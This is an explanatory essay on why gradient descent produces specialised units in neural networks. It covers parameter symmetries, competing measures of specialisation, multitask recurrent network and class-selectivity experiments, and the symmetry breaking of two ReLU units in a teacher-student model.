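# Why training by gradient descent tends to produce specialised units in neural networks

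## What is a specialised unit, and why does it need explaining?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts. Each part, called a *unit* or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, usually by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

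Nothing in gradient descent assigns roles to individual units, yet researchers keep finding units in trained networks that seem to have specific roles. Some units in image networks respond to edges or curves. In networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock), single units come to represent single frequencies. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several examples from earlier work. Many other units respond to several unrelated things, and in some networks most units do. The tendency to specialise is therefore partial, and researchers have not agreed on one explanation for it.

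### A network with one hidden layer

Much of the theory concerns a small network with a single layer of units between input and output, the *hidden layer*. With m hidden units and one output, it computes

f(x) = a₁ φ(w₁·x) + a₂ φ(w₂·x) + … + aₘ φ(wₘ·x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x).

The input x is a list of numbers. Unit j has its own list of incoming weights wⱼ, and the weighted sum wⱼ·x is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The *activation function* φ turns this sum into the unit's response, and the readout weight aⱼ sets how strongly and with which sign that response counts towards the output. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, inside each φ, which the formula omits for simplicity.

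Two activation functions come up throughout the subject. ReLU returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls it the most popular choice. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

We can picture wⱼ as an arrow in the space of inputs. Among inputs of equal length, the weighted sum is largest for the one that points the same way as the arrow. A ReLU unit outputs a positive value for inputs in the half of the space that its arrow points into, and zero for inputs in the other half. A *feature*, meaning a property of the input that helps to predict the output, is often a direction in the same space, so we can measure how closely a unit's arrow lines up with it.

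The *loss* measures error. For a training set of inputs x with correct answers y, a common choice is the average of (f(x) − y)². Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, and for the incoming weights of unit j that slope is

the average over the training set of 2 (f(x) − y) · aⱼ · φ′(wⱼ·x) · x,

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function (for ReLU, 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off). So each step adds to wⱼ, or subtracts from it, the inputs on which the unit is active, in proportion to the network's error on them. The other units enter this formula only through f(x), their joint output. No term rewards a unit for doing one thing well.

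Before training, practitioners set the weights to random values, often close to zero, so that units start out different. Two units that start with identical incoming weights and readouts have identical slopes at every step, so they remain copies of each other throughout training.

### Three ways to call a unit specialised

"Specialised" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In one sense, a unit is specialised if its weight vector wⱼ lies along one feature, or along the few directions that matter for one group of inputs. Abedsoltan and colleagues use data that fall into clusters, each with a centre and its own direction that predicts the answer. They score a unit by projecting wⱼ onto the plane spanned by a cluster's centre and its predictive direction, then measuring the fraction of wⱼ's length that remains. A score of 1 means that wⱼ lies entirely in that plane, and they call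 a unit specialised if it scores at least 0.9.

A unit can also be specialised in its responses, meaning that it is active on one kind of input and nearly inactive on the rest. Such a unit is usually called *monosemantic*, while one that responds to several unrelated things is called *mixed* (or polysemantic). Abedsoltan and colleagues measure this by the share of a unit's squared activity that comes from its own cluster. With 25 equally common clusters, a unit that fired equally on all of them would score 0.04. In their networks, many units with well-aligned weights are also monosemantic, but alignment does not guarantee it.

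The remaining meaning is causal, and is tested by switching the unit off (an *ablation*) to see which of the network's abilities get worse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) take their standard of proof from neuroscience. They look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms ability A and spares B, while removing another harms B and spares A. They treat selective responses as only a proxy for this.

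The three can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose, to invent a case, that inputs come in two kinds, A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2), that the correct outputs are +1 for A and −1 for B, and that the sign of the output counts as the network's answer. Two ReLU units solve the task:

f(x) = −φ(x₁) + 3 φ(x₁ − x₂).

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Response to A | 2 | 1 |
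| Response to B | 1 | 0 |
| Output for A without this unit (correct: +1) | 3 | −2 |
| Output for B without this unit (correct: −1) | 0 | −1 |

Unit 1 is a pure x₁ unit by its weights, but its responses lean towards A, with four-fifths of its squared activity coming from A inputs. Ablation identifies it as a B unit, because without it the network still gets the sign right on A but gives no answer on B. Unit 1 pushes every output downwards, and unit 2 outweighs this effect on A inputs, so only B depends on unit 1. Unit 2's weights split evenly between the two features (its alignment with x₁ is about 0.71, well short of 0.9), yet it responds only to A and removing it harms only A.

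Such disagreements also occur outside toy cases. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks. In the networks with tanh units, some units looked weakly selective for one task, but switching them off damaged the other task under test so much that the effect was not selective. Each measure is also incomplete. Weights alone don't show which inputs actually occur, and responses don't show whether the readout uses the unit. The effect of ablation depends on the rest of the network, since a spare copy of the unit elsewhere can mask the loss. A claim that "units specialise" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

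### Why the loss leaves the choice open

The loss compares outputs with correct answers, so it depends on the weights only through the function f. Two weight settings that produce the same f therefore have the same loss, even if their units compute different things. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys *symmetries*, which are changes to the weights that leave the function or its loss unchanged. How much the weights can change in this way depends on the activation function.

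The extreme case is a network without one. Stack the incoming weights of all hidden units as the rows of a matrix W, and put the readout weights in a matrix V with one row per output. The network then computes f(x) = VWx. Now choose any rotation Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity (Qᵀ undoes the turn), and replace W by QW and V by VQᵀ. The output becomes

(VQᵀ)(QW)x = V(QᵀQ)Wx = VWx,

which is what it was before. The hidden layer now carries something different, but the readout turns it back.

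Say the input contains two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and the task is to report both. One solution has a unit for each, so that the hidden layer carries (s₁, s₂) and each output copies one unit. Turn the layer by 45 degrees and the two units carry

u₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

the normalised difference and sum. Each unit is now an even blend. The outputs recover the signals as s₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and s₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, with no error at all. Judged by the loss, the tidy layer and the blended layer tie, and so does every angle in between. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use the same construction to make the general point: in a linear network a single unit could stand for any feature at all.

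One might hope that some other part of training breaks the tie. In this linear case it doesn't. A penalty on the sum of squared weights is no help, because rotation preserves lengths. Nor is gradient descent itself: start from QW and VQᵀ instead of W and V, and every slope turns by the same Q, so the whole run is a rotated copy of the original. A starting point whose weights all come independently from the same zero-centred bell curve favours no angle either. Units that carried exactly s₁ and s₂ would be a coincidence, a few angles out of a full circle. (For linear layers the freedom is wider still, since any invertible mixing of the units will do if the readout undoes it.)

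ReLU removes most of this freedom. If we apply it to the two hidden units above and feed in s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1, the tidy layer passes (0, 1) through unchanged. The blended layer produces about (−0.71, 0.71), but ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. The readout then returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), so the rotated network no longer computes the same function.

A ReLU unit puts a crease in f along the boundary wⱼ·x = 0, because it contributes nothing on one side and a slope of aⱼwⱼ on the other. Anyone who could evaluate f at any input could find the crease and measure the change of slope across it. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) recounts how researchers use this method to reconstruct the weights of unknown ReLU networks by querying them. But these measurements don't determine which unit in the list made the crease, or how the size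 of the product aⱼwⱼ divides between aⱼ and wⱼ.

Two symmetries correspond to these two gaps, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes both out for networks of this form. One can reorder the units, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. And one can multiply wⱼ by any positive number c while dividing aⱼ by c, because φ(cz) = cφ(z) for ReLU. Neither change turns a dedicated unit into a blend. Reordering moves a job to another place in the list, and rescaling changes only the length of an arrow. (Tanh allows reordering as well, but in place of rescaling it allows only a flip of sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).)

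Some weight settings have further symmetries, which mathematicians have now catalogued for networks with one hidden layer. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries for a dense set of weight settings, meaning that there is such a setting arbitrarily close to any other. Further symmetries appear when a unit has a zero readout or zero incoming weights, or when two units point the same way. They can also come from the identity φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. Reversing a unit's arrow keeps its crease but changes f by a linear term, and several such terms can cancel. In Ramakrishnan's example, three units with equal readouts have the arrows (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. Reversing all three together gives the same function after the constants are adjusted.

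The symmetries of deeper networks are harder to characterise. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has a region of weight settings where the network's function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct regions where the weights have further redundancy even though no unit is superfluous. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) traces some of this redundancy to the way layers combine. We can safely say that reordering and positive rescaling are the symmetries that hold in every ReLU network at every weight setting.

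An activation function makes the choice of directions matter, but it doesn't follow that the best choice is one feature per unit. By the identity u = φ(u) − φ(−u), a pair of opposed ReLU units can carry any signal u without loss. Four ReLU units can therefore represent s₁ and s₂ perfectly, whether each pair carries one feature or a blend of both. Where the target function has no creases of its own, the freedom to mix features returns as soon as there are units to spare. Even where it does have creases, the training set is finite, and quite different weights may fit it about equally well. Tanh networks also lack the rotation symmetry, yet in those that Saha and colleagues studied, the separation between tasks appeared along rotated directions and not in single units.

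### Three questions and the candidate answers

The puzzle is really three questions, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

Units all have the same form and follow the same update rule, and when their starting weights are small and random, they have almost no influence on the output at first. An explanation of specialisation has to show how training turns slight differences in those weights into different roles.

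*Why does each unit come to represent one feature?* Units could all differ without being specialised, because each could represent a different mix of features.

Specialisation along single units needs explaining because a network could instead separate its features or tasks along directions that cut across many units, as in the tanh networks just mentioned. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that it is not obvious why single units should represent single features when a linear network can use any set of axes. Some evidence suggests that the axes are not arbitrary in practice. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks of the same design trained from different random starts, and found that their responses matched better unit by unit than after a rotation. Brown and colleagues found that retraining the later layers of an image network could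 not make up for random rotations of the earlier ones, but also that separate training runs do not converge on one common set of units.

The proposed explanations address different parts of the question. *Symmetry breaking* is the idea that small random differences between units grow because each unit's gradient depends on its current weights. *Competition inside a unit* would leave one feature dominant if the weight on a feature grew faster the larger it was. *Competition between units* arises because they share the same error, so once some units account for a feature, little error remains to pull others towards it. *Penalties* on large weights or high activity would favour dedicated units wherever they do the same work as blends with smaller weights or less activity. *Preferred axes* arise because the activation function, and some optimisers, act on each unit or weight separately. *Toy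 Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as an incentive for features to line up with units, but not a guarantee. The *structure of the data* may determine whether units specialise when inputs fall into groups that need different treatment, as in the clustered problems of Abedsoltan and colleagues.

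## How specialised are the units of trained networks?

Some of the clearest specialised units appear in recurrent networks that learn many tasks at once. Recurrent networks carry activity over from one time step to the next, so they can hold a stimulus in memory or weigh evidence that arrives gradually, and neuroscientists use them as simple models of brain circuits. In 2019 a group of neuroscientists trained networks of 256 units to each perform 20 tasks taken from animal experiments, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction, or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

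After training, the units fell into clusters. Within a cluster, the units' activity varied during the same few tasks and stayed nearly constant during the others. Switching off a whole cluster reduced performance on tasks that needed a particular computation but had little effect on the rest.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function, though. The group trained 256 networks with different combinations of settings, using ReLU, tanh, a version of tanh that outputs zero for negative sums, and *softplus*, a smooth approximation of ReLU, ln(1 + eᶻ), whose output is always positive. More than 80% of the ReLU and softplus networks formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with either form of tanh formed only two, the smallest number the clustering method could return. The starting weights and the penalties on weights or activity made much less difference.

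### Two tasks, unit by unit

Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 tasks and compared softplus networks with tanh networks. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task, so any difference in how the tasks are divided among their units does not reflect a difference in performance.

To see how a unit splits its activity between two tasks, A and B, they used *fractional task variance*, a measure from the 2019 work:

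FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B).

V_A is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A at the last moment of the stimulus, and V_B is the same for task B. Average activity would be a poor substitute, since a unit that is equally active on every trial of a task carries no information about the stimulus. A unit with an FTV of +1 varies only in task A, one with −1 only in task B, and one with 0 equally in both. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other.

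The main comparison uses two tasks that have no computation in common. Anti requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1 requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus, 74% of the units were specialised for one of these tasks, and the scores clustered near both ends of the scale. With tanh, 30% were specialised, and the scores formed one broad hump around zero.

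These percentages only describe responses, so Saha and colleagues tested what the network depends on by switching off one group of units at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy on both tasks. They summarise the result in a *double dissociation index*. Each ablation has an intended effect, the drop in accuracy on the group's own task, and a side effect, the drop on the other task. The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect, or zero if the difference is negative.

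Suppose removing the first group lowers accuracy by 0.8 on Anti and 0.1 on DM1, while removing the second lowers it by 0.7 on DM1 and 0.2 on Anti. The index is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With perfect separation, it would approach 1.

The same test works for directions that cut across units. At every time step, one multiplies the list of unit activities by a matrix Q, sets some of the resulting coordinates to zero, and multiplies by the inverse of Q to return to the original units. If Q is a rotation, this removes a group of perpendicular directions, each of which may involve all 256 units. If Q is a more general invertible matrix, the directions need not be perpendicular. Saha and colleagues trained these matrices so that a simple readout could solve Anti from one block of coordinates and DM1 from another, then ran the ablations on new trials.

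| Anti and DM1 | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task (by FTV) | 74% | 30% |
| Index after ablating units chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index after ablating rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index after ablating directions from a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks therefore have specialised units in the causal sense as well, although a rotation still separates the tasks somewhat better than the units do. In the tanh networks, the unit-level index is zero because the side effects were at least as large as the intended effects.

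Saha and colleagues also trained the choice of units, using a method that can reorder units but not blend them. This made the comparison with rotations fairer, because training had chosen the rotated directions while a simple ranking had chosen the units. In the tanh networks, training the choice of units raised the index only to 0.08, still far below the 0.37 reached by a trained rotation.

### Is the hidden separation real?

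A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network does not have. This is a serious worry for a matrix with 256 × 256 adjustable entries.

The best evidence that a map's flexibility alone isn't enough to separate functions comes from a second set of experiments, on ten tanh networks. The networks received moving coloured dots in simplified numerical form and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Neither units nor rotations separated the two functions, but a general linear map did, with an index of about 0.28 when each function had 15 directions. Removing the motion directions reduced accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour, and removing the colour directions had the reverse effect. Saha and colleagues then tried random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts as the learned ones but pointed in different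 directions. Their average index was 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.010.

The method also finds little separation between tasks that share a computation, as it should. DM1 has a delayed version, in which the two stimuli arrive at different times and the network must remember the first, and another version in which a cue indicates which of two inputs to attend to. Both require the same comparison as DM1. When DM1 was paired with either version, the best index that any linear map achieved was about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. Whether a network is specialised therefore depends on which functions are compared. The same softplus network has separate units for Anti and DM1, but no separable parts that the method can find for DM1 and its delayed version.

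Work by Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, helps to explain the result. They trained networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. Then they measured how much each unit varied in each period. Units grouped by the computation that a period required, and tasks that needed the same computation used the same group. Silencing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another, which was active when the network had to respond in the opposite direction, barely changed the internal activity in tasks that called for a direct response. In these networks a unit's role is often a step that several tasks share, and a test that pits one task against another can overlook it. (The number of clusters is partly a matter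 of taste, since it depends on where one cuts a tree of similarities, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge.)

They also compared activation functions. Tanh networks grouped the task periods in much the same way as the others, but the groups did not line up with single units. Driscoll and colleagues suggested that the clusters still existed along other directions, and ablations by Saha and colleagues support this for at least one pair of tasks. The discussion of preferred axes covers why the separation lines up with units under softplus but not under tanh.

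### Image and language models

Multitask recurrent networks are small, and researchers choose their tasks to be distinct. Larger models trained on photographs or text have less neatly specialised units.

For image models, Saha and colleagues tested whether *content* (what the picture shows) and *style* (its colours, textures and manner of painting) occupy different units. They repainted 100 photographs in each of 100 artistic styles, so each of the 10,000 test images shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. They divided a layer into a content part and a style part, found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each part, and counted how many shared its content and how many shared its style. Their selectivity ratio for style is the share of style matches in the style part divided by the share in the content part. The ratio for content is the share of content matches in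 the content part divided by the share in the style part. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

In Swin-Base, a transformer-based image model, dividing up the original units gave ratios of 1.10 for style and 1.02 for content. Applying a rotation first raised the ratios to 7.2 and 2.6, and applying a general linear map instead raised them to 16.1 and 5.3. Most other image models showed the same order, with the original units lowest and the general linear map highest. The ResNet family of image networks was the main exception, because neighbours in those networks seldom shared a style however the layer was divided.

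The language models ranged from 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The test set paired each sentence with paraphrases, which keep its meaning, and with sentences that keep its grammatical pattern but use different words. The score again compares how often the two parts of the layer find the matching sentences. It is 0 if both find them equally often and 1 if only the intended part does.

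When only the nearest neighbour counted, dividing the units gave scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. Rotation gave 0.85 and 0.67, and a general linear map 0.94 and 0.66. (These figures are for GPT-2 XL according to the paper's text, but for Pythia 410M according to the table's caption. The same pattern appeared across the models tested.) So grammar was somewhat concentrated in particular units, more than either property was in the image model. The scores for meaning are weaker evidence of separation than they appear, because paraphrases often share words with the original.

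These tests removed nothing from the image and language models, although the paper's abstract mentions ablation. They show where information about content or grammar is easy to find, but the models may not rely on those directions to produce their outputs. In the recurrent networks trained on the motion and colour task, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion or the colour, accounting for about three-quarters of the variance, but removing those directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

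The unit-by-unit agreement between training runs in *Soft Matching Distance* suggests that units might be far from arbitrary, even if the same units carry both content and style. The method pairs the units of two networks so that partners respond as similarly as possible to the same images, and scores the match by the average correlation between partners. It then turns the axes of one network step by step towards a random rotation, finding the best pairing again at each step. If the original axes had no special status, turning them would not change the score on average.

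The score fell steadily as the rotation grew. This happened in early and late layers of small ResNets trained from different random starts to recognise objects in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. It also happened in comparisons between the ResNet and VGG16, which has a different design, and between networks trained on different sets of photographs.

The agreement is a good reason to look for something in training that favours the unit axes, but it doesn't show what the units do, because two runs could converge on the same mixed units and produce the same result. In the first layer of an image network, we can inspect the weights directly. Many units there detect edges, and a random rotation of the weights largely destroys the pattern. We can't interpret deeper layers this way, and *Soft Matching Distance* notes that most hidden units have no evident meaning to a human observer.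 The method is appealing because it doesn't need labels for them.

### Does a network need selective units?

Units in image networks often respond more strongly to one class of object than to others. This *class selectivity* is easy to measure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the amount of selectivity during training to test whether networks use these units to recognise the class.

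Their units are channels, each of which applies one set of weights at every position in the image. For each channel they averaged the activity over positions and over all images of a class, and computed

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean response to the unit's favourite class and μ_rest the mean response to all the others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They added the network's average index to the training loss:

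loss = classification error − α × average SI.

With a positive α, gradient descent lowers the loss by making units more selective as well as by classifying better. With a negative α, selectivity adds to the loss, so training makes units less selective.

A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of labelled photographs, had an average index of 0.35, which corresponds to a unit that responds about twice as strongly to one class as to the rest. It classified 51.6% of the test images correctly. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index was 0.12, about a third of its normal value, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the normal network's. Accuracy began to fall only when the index dropped below about 0.10.

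In other networks, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos could divide the average selectivity index of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10 by 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. Dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. When they cut the index of a VGG16 to a fifth, its accuracy fell by half a point.

Increasing selectivity was harmful in every case. Even the smallest positive α tested significantly reduced the ResNet18's accuracy, and at α = 5 it fell to about 25%.

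A network could reduce the penalty by moving class selectivity from single units to rotated directions, where the tanh networks keep their separation between tasks. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had mostly lost selectivity rather than moved it. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed, which makes sense so close to an output layer that has to distinguish the classes.

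A selective unit may be unimportant, since later layers may make little use of it. Conversely, ablating a useful unit may have little effect if the network has spare copies of it. Leavitt and Morcos raise this second problem with earlier studies that relied on ablating single units. They add that ablating a unit after training can't show whether the network had to develop selective units, because the rest of the training relied on that unit being present. They answer that question with their own method, at least for class selectivity in the image classifiers they tested.

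The class selectivity index measures only a unit's preference for one of the labelled classes, not specialisation in general. A unit that responds only to fur, or to a particular curve, would score low because it helps to recognise many classes. Leavitt and Morcos mention an earlier study in which ablating units with a strong preference for edges of one orientation did more damage than ablating other units. A network could therefore lose its class selectivity without performing worse and still be full of units that each detect one useful feature.

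Selectivity could affect more than test accuracy. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises follow-up experiments by the same researchers. Networks with less class selectivity were more robust to natural changes to the images, but could be easier to fool with small alterations computed from the network's own gradients.

### Selectivity early in training

If class-selective units are mostly unnecessary, why does ordinary training produce them? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by following ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes (*epochs*) over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

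Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. Likewise, in most of the early and middle layers, switching off the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later.

At every stage, however, switching off the same number of *random* units in those layers did even more damage. The selective units there mattered more at the start than at the end, but they were never the most important ones. In the last group of layers, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout.

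Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, twenty times as heavily as in the setting that had helped the ResNet18. If the penalty applied from the start, accuracy suffered for the rest of training. If it started after the first epoch or any time up to the fifth, the networks did about as well as normal ones. If it applied from the start but ended after a few epochs, the networks took more than 20 epochs to recover.

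"On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training" concludes that class-selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from a short period in which the network needs them. Representations in early and late layers are unusually similar during that period, as they would be if the whole network were close to linear. The paper speculates that the network may need selective units in early layers then because they could offer a crude shortcut to the answer.

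The experiment may instead show only that a heavy extra term in the loss disrupts the first steps of learning, whatever it penalises. Two of the findings leave this possibility open. A penalty as mild as the one Leavitt and Morcos had used made little difference even from the start, and heavily rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made the network much worse. Under either reading, a selective unit in a finished network may exist because of conditions that no longer hold, so a theory of specialisation based only on which final arrangement is best could miss the cause.

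### What there is to explain

Specialised units are common enough to need an explanation, and in the multitask networks with softplus, some of them perform separate functions that the output depends on. But in the same experiments, changing the activation function more than halved the share of specialised units without reducing performance. In larger models, content and style could be easy to separate along directions that no single unit represents. A good theory therefore also has to explain the mixed units.

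## How do units that start out alike come to differ?

Before training, hidden units differ only in their random starting weights. Gradient descent can turn these small differences into separate roles, but it cannot make two identical units differ.

### Why identical units stay identical

The slope of the loss for a unit's incoming weights combines the network's error with the inputs and the unit's own weights. The slope for its readout aⱼ has the same ingredients. It is

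the average of 2 (f(x) − y) · φ(wⱼ·x).

Suppose units 1 and 2 have equal incoming weights and equal readouts. The error f(x) − y depends on the output of the whole network, so it is the same in both units' formulas. Everything else in the formulas depends only on the unit's own weights, which are also the same. Both units therefore receive the same update at every step and remain equal throughout training. If all m units of a layer start out equal, the network always computes m·a·φ(w·x), which a single unit with readout m·a could also compute.

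Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slopes from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, but this doesn't make two identical units differ, because both receive the same examples and so the same update. Only noise that affects each unit separately can make them differ, such as independent random changes to their weights or switching off randomly chosen units during training. In ordinary networks, units come to differ mainly because their starting weights are random.

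### Why a small difference can grow

If two units with equal readouts differ slightly, we can write w₁ = s + δ and w₂ = s − δ, where s is their average and δ is half their difference. Swapping the units changes δ to −δ but leaves the network's function, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss is thus symmetric in δ, so wherever it is smooth, its slope with respect to δ is zero at δ = 0 and proportional to δ nearby.

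In the limit of very small steps, which theorists call *gradient flow*, a small difference along a suitable direction then follows

dδ/dt = μδ, so that δ(t) = δ(0) · exp(μt),

for as long as the average s stays roughly where it is. The sign of μ depends on how the loss curves. If it curves upwards as the units separate, μ is negative and they drift back together. If it curves downwards, μ is positive and the difference grows exponentially. When the loss has no slope at all at such a point, but falls in some directions and rises in others, the point is a *saddle*, named after the shape of a mountain pass.

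Training can stay near a saddle for a long time because the slopes there are small. That time depends only logarithmically on the starting difference. With μ = 0.6, a difference of 0.0001 takes about 11.5 units of time to grow to 0.1, and one ten times smaller takes only about 3.8 units more.

### The plateau

Researchers often use a *teacher-student model* to watch units separate. A teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a student network of the same kind learns from the labels. Since researchers know the teacher's weights, they can check which teacher unit, if any, each student unit comes to match.

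They measure this with *overlaps*. If vₙ is the weight vector of teacher unit n, scaled to length 1, the overlaps are

Rⱼₙ = wⱼ·vₙ between student unit j and teacher unit n,

Qⱼₖ = wⱼ·wₖ between student units j and k.

(Physicists usually use longer vectors and divide by the number of inputs, which is equivalent.) Specialisation here means specialisation by weights. With two units in each network, an unspecialised student has four equal values of R. In a fully specialised student, R is 1 for each matched pair, and it is 0 for the other pairs if the teacher's vectors are perpendicular.

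In 1995, Saad and Solla studied a student network trained to match a teacher network. They showed that when the student has few hidden units and many inputs, a small set of differential equations for the overlaps between units describes the whole course of training. The error falls quickly, stalls on a plateau, and then decays exponentially (summarised in Worschech and Rosenow, 2024, *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*). An unstable fixed point of the equations, where every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, causes the stall (recounted in Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*). Near this point, small initial asymmetries grow exponentially until each student unit aligns with one teacher unit.

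How long the error stalls also depends on the inputs. The classical calculation assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction. Worschech and Rosenow made the variances unequal while keeping their total fixed. In networks with two sigmoidal (S-shaped) units, the stall became shorter and eventually disappeared as the number of distinct variances increased, so specialisation doesn't require a long stall.

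### Two ReLU units, step by step

The smallest network in which units can divide the work has two of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, follow it from start to finish. Their teacher computes

f\*(x) = φ(v₁·x) + φ(v₂·x),

where φ is ReLU and the vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and meet at an angle α of at most 90 degrees. The student computes f(x) = φ(w₁·x) + φ(w₂·x), and only w₁ and w₂ can change. Inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, and the loss L is half the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs. The student thus has unlimited data.

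Two directions matter most. The *bisector* lies halfway between v₁ and v₂, and the *splitting direction* runs along v₁ − v₂. To see why the units first move to the bisector, expand the square, with angle brackets for averages over inputs:

L = ½⟨f\*²⟩ − ⟨f\* f⟩ + ½⟨f²⟩.

The first term is constant. The second measures correlation with the target and is a sum of contributions, one for each student unit. The last term contains the product ⟨φ(w₁·x) φ(w₂·x)⟩, which is the only place where the two units affect each other.

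For ReLU units these averages have an exact formula. Two weight vectors u and v at an angle θ give

⟨φ(u·x) φ(v·x)⟩ = |u| |v| ℓ(θ), with ℓ(θ) = [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / 2π.

The function ℓ falls from 0.5 at 0 degrees to about 0.378 at 45 degrees and 0.159 at 90 degrees.

While the student's weights are small, correlation dominates, because it is proportional to their length and the last term to the square of their length. Each unit then follows the same correlation function, unaffected by the other. For teachers at 90 degrees, a student vector of length 1 has a correlation of 2ℓ(45°) ≈ 0.755 with the target if it lies on the bisector, but only ℓ(0°) + ℓ(90°) ≈ 0.659 if it lies on one of the teacher's vectors. The bisector is therefore better for both units. Li and colleagues prove that it is the unique best direction, and they extend the result to any number of student units and to any number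 of teacher vectors that all meet at the same angle of at most 90 degrees. (With exactly two teacher vectors, it holds up to about 127.5 degrees.)

Correlation alone would therefore bring both units to the bisector and leave them there. To see what the interaction between units adds, compare two arrangements of student vectors of length 1, again with teachers at 90 degrees:

| Part of the loss | Both on the bisector | One on each teacher vector |
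|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Correlation with the target | −1.511 | −1.318 |
| Each unit's own square | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Product of the two units | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| Total | 0.148 | 0.000 |

The bisector is better by 0.193 in correlation but worse by 0.341 in the product, because two units that respond to the same inputs duplicate each other's output.

The collapse happens quickly, because the speed at which a weight vector turns is inversely proportional to its length. Once both vectors lie on the bisector, only their lengths r₁ and r₂ still change. For 90 degrees, the loss depends on the combined length r = r₁ + r₂ as

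L ≈ 0.659 − 0.755 r + 0.25 r²,

which is lowest at r ≈ 1.51. For other angles, the best combined length is (2/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]. Both lengths grow at the same speed, so units that start with small, similar lengths reach about 0.755 each. All four overlaps R are then about 0.53, the same kind of equality as on Saad and Solla's plateau. The loss is about 0.089, which means that two copies of one unit have already removed about 87% of the initial error.

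The copies can reduce the remaining error by moving apart. For inputs of length 1 in the plane of v₁ and v₂, the student's output on the bisector is 1.51, slightly above the target of 1.41. At 60 degrees to either side, its output is 0.76 and the target is 0.97. At 90 degrees, its output is 0 and the target is 0.71. Turning both copies' vectors the same way would reduce the error on one side but increase it on the other, whereas if they turn in opposite directions, each reduces the error on the side it turns towards.

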